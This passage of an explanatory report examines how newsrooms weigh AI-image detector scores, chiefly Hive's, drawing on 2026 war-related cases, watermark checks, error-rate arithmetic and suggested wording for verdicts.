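Such a user might still have considered who had posted the video. Tal Hagin, an analyst who specialises in verifying AI-generated media, told BOOM that claiming a video from an official government account is AI-made needs "a completely different level of proof" from claiming the same of a random TikTok clip.

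A search for other disputed verdicts by Hive's detector on named news images since 2023 found no confirmed case, and no fact-check corrected because of one. In the closest case, Alphonso's BOOM article on the Erbil fire, the error was probably BOOM's rather than the detector's. The lack of other cases is only weak evidence that errors are rare. The café error was discovered because the video showed a prime minister and the café had its own pictures, and few people who film an air strike have either advantage.

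### Dismissing real evidence as fake

The pro-Iran and anti-Israel accounts that used the score against Netanyahu were exploiting what researchers call the liar's dividend, the benefit people gain when the existence of fakes lets them dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made. Typically, a politician dismisses an embarrassing recording this way. In the café case, the accounts dismissed an opponent's proof that he was alive. Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, told BOOM that the tactic requires no evidence beyond the general claim that AI has made it impossible to know what is real. A percentage from a commercial detector still helps, because it looks like a measurement.

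Some people fabricate evidence that an image is AI-generated. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, by anlen and Alimardani of WITNESS (2026), describes a case involving photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist said the photographs were very likely AI-generated, and posted coloured "heatmaps" of them and answers from Gemini and ChatGPT. Two specialists who looked at the heatmaps doubted them, and one thought the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated. A second photographer had taken pictures of the same scene seconds later from another position.

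Others apply a real forensic method to the wrong material. On 9 March, *The New York Times* published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement of Iran's new supreme leader. A group calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said in a thread that its analysis showed the picture was fabricated. It had analyzed a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons and borders still around the photograph. Screenshots add compression marks that don't indicate whether the original is authentic. The thread got more than 600,000 views.

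anlen and Alimardani don't link either case to Hive's detector. The café video differs from both because the score was genuine and anyone could have obtained it by uploading the clip. Someone who wants to discredit a photograph can also shop around. If a person had run NewsGuard's 15 authentic images through all five detectors and kept only the worst result for each, they would have had an AI verdict against at least six of the images and possibly as many as ten. None of those verdicts would have come from Hive's detector. But a person who is shopping for a verdict doesn't need every detector to be unreliable, and readers who see one screenshot can't tell how many other results the person threw away.

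### AI-edited pictures of real events

A false claim that an image is fake is harder to rebut when the claim is partly true. In March 2026, many people shared a sharp photograph of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. Some media outlets published it, although the pilot appears to have only four fingers on each hand. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, by Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, reports that AFP's fact-checkers found Google's SynthID watermark in the photograph. The article is a version of the AFP report that also traced the Erbil picture.

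The event still seems to have been real. A video of the scene had circulated since 2 March, satellite images confirmed the location, and there were reports that day that Kuwait had shot down three US warplanes by mistake. AFP also found an earlier copy of the photograph on Telegram, identical except that it was blurry, and detection tools rated that copy as real. Someone had probably used AI to sharpen it, which added invented detail to the pilot's face and produced the wrong number of fingers.

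"AI-generated" would be a defensible label for the sharpened file, but many readers would take it to mean that no pilot had come down in Kuwait. "Real" would also be misleading, because the face is partly a guess. AFP's report doesn't give a score from Hive's detector for this photograph. The detector flagged four of NewsGuard's light edits and passed 11, so it could have either flagged or passed this one.

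Even an edit meant to be cosmetic can change what people see. In January 2026, federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and an AI-enhanced frame from a genuine video of the shooting went viral. Pretti was holding a phone, but some users thought they saw a weapon in the enhanced frame. NewsGuard sorted its edits into light and heavy by the instructions it gave the AI tool, but in the Pretti case, asking a tool to sharpen the frame could have done as much harm as asking it to add a gun.

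A watermark check doesn't show whether AI sharpened an image or invented what is in it either, and it is sometimes wrong. The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check the White House's altered arrest picture in January. The first check indicated that Google's AI tools had manipulated the image, but the third indicated that they had not made it.

In October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. They could be mistaken, because someone might have retouched a picture before it reached them, but Google updated the detector after the investigation. The SynthID result for the pilot photograph is better supported than those five labels because AFP also had the malformed hands and the blurry earlier copy as evidence.

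## How much weight should a newsroom give a score?

A high score from Hive's detector is a good reason to investigate an image and can support a verdict that rests on other evidence, but it isn't enough for a verdict by itself. A low score deserves even less weight if someone may have used AI to edit a real photograph. Most published guidance for journalists is similar, although fact-checkers disagree about whether detectors are worth using at all.

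### Where fact-checkers disagree

Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* (April 2025) takes the most sceptical position. The charity wrote that it had not found online detection tools reliable and did not routinely use them. Its staff looked for inconsistencies in the picture, ran reverse image searches, asked whether the scene was plausible and consulted experts such as Hany Farid. Even then they often wrote "likely" or "almost certainly", because they couldn't rule out that someone had made the picture another way.

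Full Fact doesn't name the tools it tried or explain how they failed, so its judgment is weak evidence about Hive's detector. It was also discussing tools that are said to settle the question "for certain", and a tool that can't do that can still provide useful evidence.

Full Fact doesn't seem to have announced a change of policy on such tools since then. Its *How to spot AI-generated images*, still online in November 2026, doesn't recommend any detector. Full Fact does use watermark checks, which it already counted as evidence in 2025. Its *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) bases its verdict on a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools.

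VERA Files uses detectors, but its head of online verification, Celine Samson, told a London conference in November 2025 that she had instructed her team to "never rely just on one tool" (VERA Files, 2025). The rule is sensible, but it leaves open whether two detectors would be enough. VERA Files' check of the Taiwan pictures, published three months before Samson spoke, cited no detector other than Hive's.

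AFP similarly says in *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* that fact-checkers, including its own, often rely on visual detection tools but also need other evidence, such as open-source data, because the tools make errors.

Emmanuelle Saliba, a former ABC journalist who joined the detection company GetReal, described its product as one "layer of confirmation" in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025). The same article quotes a bolder slogan from Hive's website: "They said it couldn't be solved. We solved it."

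Guidance from 2026 is also cautious. In April, PBS published Associated Press advice that called detectors "a helpful place to start" but warned that they make mistakes. Euronews (2026) used some of the same text that month but wrote that the tools' accuracy is "up for debate". In late summer, the EBU reviewed technology companies' own detectors and found them potentially useful for an initial check, but said traditional verification was still necessary.

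The main disagreement is therefore whether a fallible score helps reporters more than it misleads them. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) summarises a 2024 University of Mississippi experiment that gives the sceptics some support. Journalists checking videos sometimes relied too much on detection tools, especially when the result matched their first instinct or their other checks were inconclusive. Both conditions apply to a dramatic picture with no traceable source. When a result contradicted the journalists' other findings, they often became less certain, and some grew suspicious of unrelated details.

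### Why copies of the same picture get different results

In February 2024, shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente of WITNESS tested several free or cheap detectors, including Hive's. They describe the results in *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, a guide that the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) republished. They mostly don't say which detector made which mistake, so their examples aren't evidence against Hive's in particular.

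One example was the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in May 2023. Detectors identified the full picture as AI-generated, but after the researchers cropped it to part of the right-hand side and enlarged the crop, a detector suggested it was real. The researchers also took screenshots of AI avatars from videos supporting a military coup in West Africa, and detectors misclassified more than half as not AI-generated.

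Compression can have the same effect, and social media platforms often compress files during upload. People can also degrade images deliberately. When the researchers asked the image generator DALL-E 2 for violent scenes with blur and low resolution, detectors were less likely to flag the results. Detectors also missed edits to real photographs. After the researchers replaced a car with a tank in a photograph of Ukrainian refugees, a detector rated the image "not likely to be AI-generated".

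Both detectors and generators have changed a lot since early 2024, so these failures don't give a current error rate. But people still crop and screenshot pictures before reposting them, so the problem remains. WITNESS (2025) proposed a benchmark that requires an effective detector to handle media in the formats and resolutions people commonly share.

anlen and Vázquez Llorente conclude that a "real" result doesn't prove that a picture is free of AI, and that even a picture without AI may show a staged scene. They advise journalists to tell readers which tools they used, what the known limits are and how they interpreted the confidence level. Few of the fact-checks that cite Hive's detector do all three.

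### What is a verdict worth in numbers?

Blachez and colleagues give catch rates of 60% and 73.33% for Hive's detector on real photographs heavily edited with AI. Suppose a newsroom checks 100 suspect images, 50 authentic and 50 heavily edited, and the detector never flags an authentic one. At the 60% rate, it labels 70 images authentic, and 20 of those (29%) are edited. At the 73.33% rate, the edited share is 21%.

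The value of a "fake" verdict depends more on the false-positive rate. Suppose only 10 of the 100 images are fakes and the detector catches six. If it wrongly flags 2% of the 90 authentic images, it raises 1.8 false flags on average, and about 77% of its flags are correct. At 18%, it raises 16.2 false flags, and only about 27% of its flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares of fakes, again with a 60% catch rate.

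| Fakes among 100 images | Flags that are right, at 2% false positives | Flags that are right, at 18% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 27% |
| 25 | 91% | 53% |
| 50 | 97% | 77% |

These rates are illustrative. Hive wrongly flagged none of NewsGuard's 15 authentic photographs, and 18% is roughly the highest false-positive rate consistent with that result. The true rate may be far lower. The share of AI fakes in the middle row is close to the share in everything Full Fact checks.

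The same arithmetic gives a general rule for how far a verdict should change someone's mind:

odds of a fake after the verdict = odds before × (share of fakes that get this verdict ÷ share of authentic images that get it)

If a detector catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of authentic images, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 30. If it wrongly flags 18%, a flag multiplies those odds by only 3.3. If it misses 40% of fakes and never flags an authentic image, a "real" verdict multiplies the odds by 0.4. A reporter who thought a picture had a 50% chance of being heavily edited should therefore still put that chance at 29% after a "real" verdict.

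A low score is probably more informative when the question is whether a picture is wholly AI-generated. In the University of Chicago study, Hive's detector missed only 3.17% of such pictures, although the test used clean image files of art.

### An order of work

The following sequence combines the guides' advice with lessons from the cases above, though no single guide sets it out. The detector comes fifth because its result can influence how a reporter interprets everything they look at afterwards.

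1. Find the earliest and best copy. A reverse image search may turn up a sharper version, or a post in which the creator admits using AI. For a video, the search needs a screenshot, but the detector should get the original file if the person who posted it will send one.

2. Trace the provenance. A reporter should find out who posted the picture first, whether that person could have been there, and who else was. When Gemini gave The Intercept conflicting answers about the White House's arrest picture, the outlet had better evidence. The woman's lawyer had been at the scene and said that she was not crying.

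3. Compare the picture with known images of the place and the event. Full Fact suggests searching for other angles, because several people would probably photograph a celebrity doing something unexpected. Archived weather records and the season can help too. Henk van Ess, in a guide for GIJN, describes an AI video of a supposed Israeli strike on Iran's Evin Prison that showed leafless shrubs in summer. Someone had generated it from a 2023 photograph, so the buildings could match the real prison and the video still be fake.

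4. Run a watermark check on the best copy, and on the full frame if possible.

5. Run more than one detector. Reporters should write down their provisional view first, choose the tools in advance and keep every result. The choice of tools matters. Lead Stories often pairs Hive's detector with Sightengine, but both missed many of NewsGuard's heavy edits. AI or Not did best on those, so it may cover Hive's weak spot better. But it also flagged most of the light edits, so a flag from AI or Not and a low score from Hive could simply indicate retouching.

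6. Ask a forensics expert, and don't reveal the scores until the expert has given an opinion. The expert should get the best file and the reporter's findings about where it came from.

7. Choose wording that matches the evidence.

Checking an image thoroughly may take longer than a newsroom has. Van Ess made a fake political scandal, with news anchors and protest footage, in 28 minutes for eight dollars, so his guide offers separate checks for 30 seconds, five minutes and deeper investigations. These are meant to produce a probability assessment rather than a definitive verdict. A newsroom with five minutes can do a reverse image search and a watermark check, and can run Hive's detector to decide which pictures to examine first. It shouldn't drop a picture from the queue because of a low score.

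Uploading a picture can also be risky. anlen and Vázquez Llorente warn that it is often unclear how detection sites store and use the files they receive. That matters if the picture could endanger a witness. Hive's X bot is an especially poor choice for such a picture because it replies in public.

### Watermark checks need care too

A watermark check can work well on a viral image. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes used Google's SynthID watermark to debunk a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark had survived screenshots on several platforms.

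The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence. Google opened a public checking site, SynthID.com, on 7 October 2026, but it covers only images from Google and its SynthID partners. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested it with a picture made with Grok. The site found no watermark and correctly warned that a company outside the scheme might have made the picture. A reader who saw only "SynthID was not detected" could easily miss that warning. Images made with a company's tools before it adopted SynthID will also show no watermark.

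Editing can also remove the signal. Meta has a watermark called Content Seal and a public tool that checks for it. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) reports a Reuters test of 40 images from Meta's generator. The tool verified all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. The EBU found that Google's detector missed an AI-generated picture after someone photographed it on a screen. In August, Indicator found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

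Positive results can be wrong too, as they may have been for the five politicians' images that Full Fact investigated. Before publishing an accusation based on a watermark, a reporter should ask the person who posted the picture for the original file and an explanation.

Chatbots add errors of their own. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when users uploaded a second file in a chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first. A real photograph uploaded after an AI image could therefore get a positive result. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, but newsrooms that checked several files in one chat before then should check them again. When Novak uploaded an AI picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and a McDonald's mascot, Gemini correctly called it artificial but then described an original photograph from March 2024 that doesn't seem to exist. A standalone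 checking site avoids both problems.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Imagine a viral picture of a collapsed bridge that gets a score of 97% from Hive's detector. What a newsroom should write depends mostly on what else it has found. With strong evidence, it can state the conclusion plainly and leave the score until last, or omit it:

> This picture of a collapsed bridge is AI-generated. The artist who first posted it told us he made it with an AI tool, and photographs from the same afternoon show the bridge standing. Hive's detector also rated the picture 97% likely to be AI-generated.

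With mixed evidence, both the headline and the text should include "probably" or "likely", and the article should report the results that point the other way:

> This picture is probably AI-generated, but we have not confirmed that. The railings don't match those in earlier photographs of the bridge. Hive's detector rated the picture 97% likely to be AI-generated, but a second detector gave it 35%. These detectors sometimes mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones, and we have not found the original.

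If the score is the only evidence, the newsroom doesn't have a verdict:

> We don't know whether this picture is real. Hive's AI detector rated it 97% likely to be AI-generated, but the company publishes no error rate for news photographs. We have found no other evidence either way and are trying to reach the person who posted it.

There is a good case for leaving the number out of the weak version, or for not publishing yet. If the picture turns out to be real, people who want to dismiss it can quote the percentage and attribute it to a news organisation. But if someone has already posted the score, as happened with Netanyahu's café video, readers need an explanation of why it doesn't settle whether the picture is real.

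Newsrooms should also be careful when reporting a low score. They can accurately write "Hive's detector did not flag this picture", but not "AI analysis confirms that the picture is authentic". If a newsroom has established that a real photograph was retouched, it should say which parts changed and whether the event happened.
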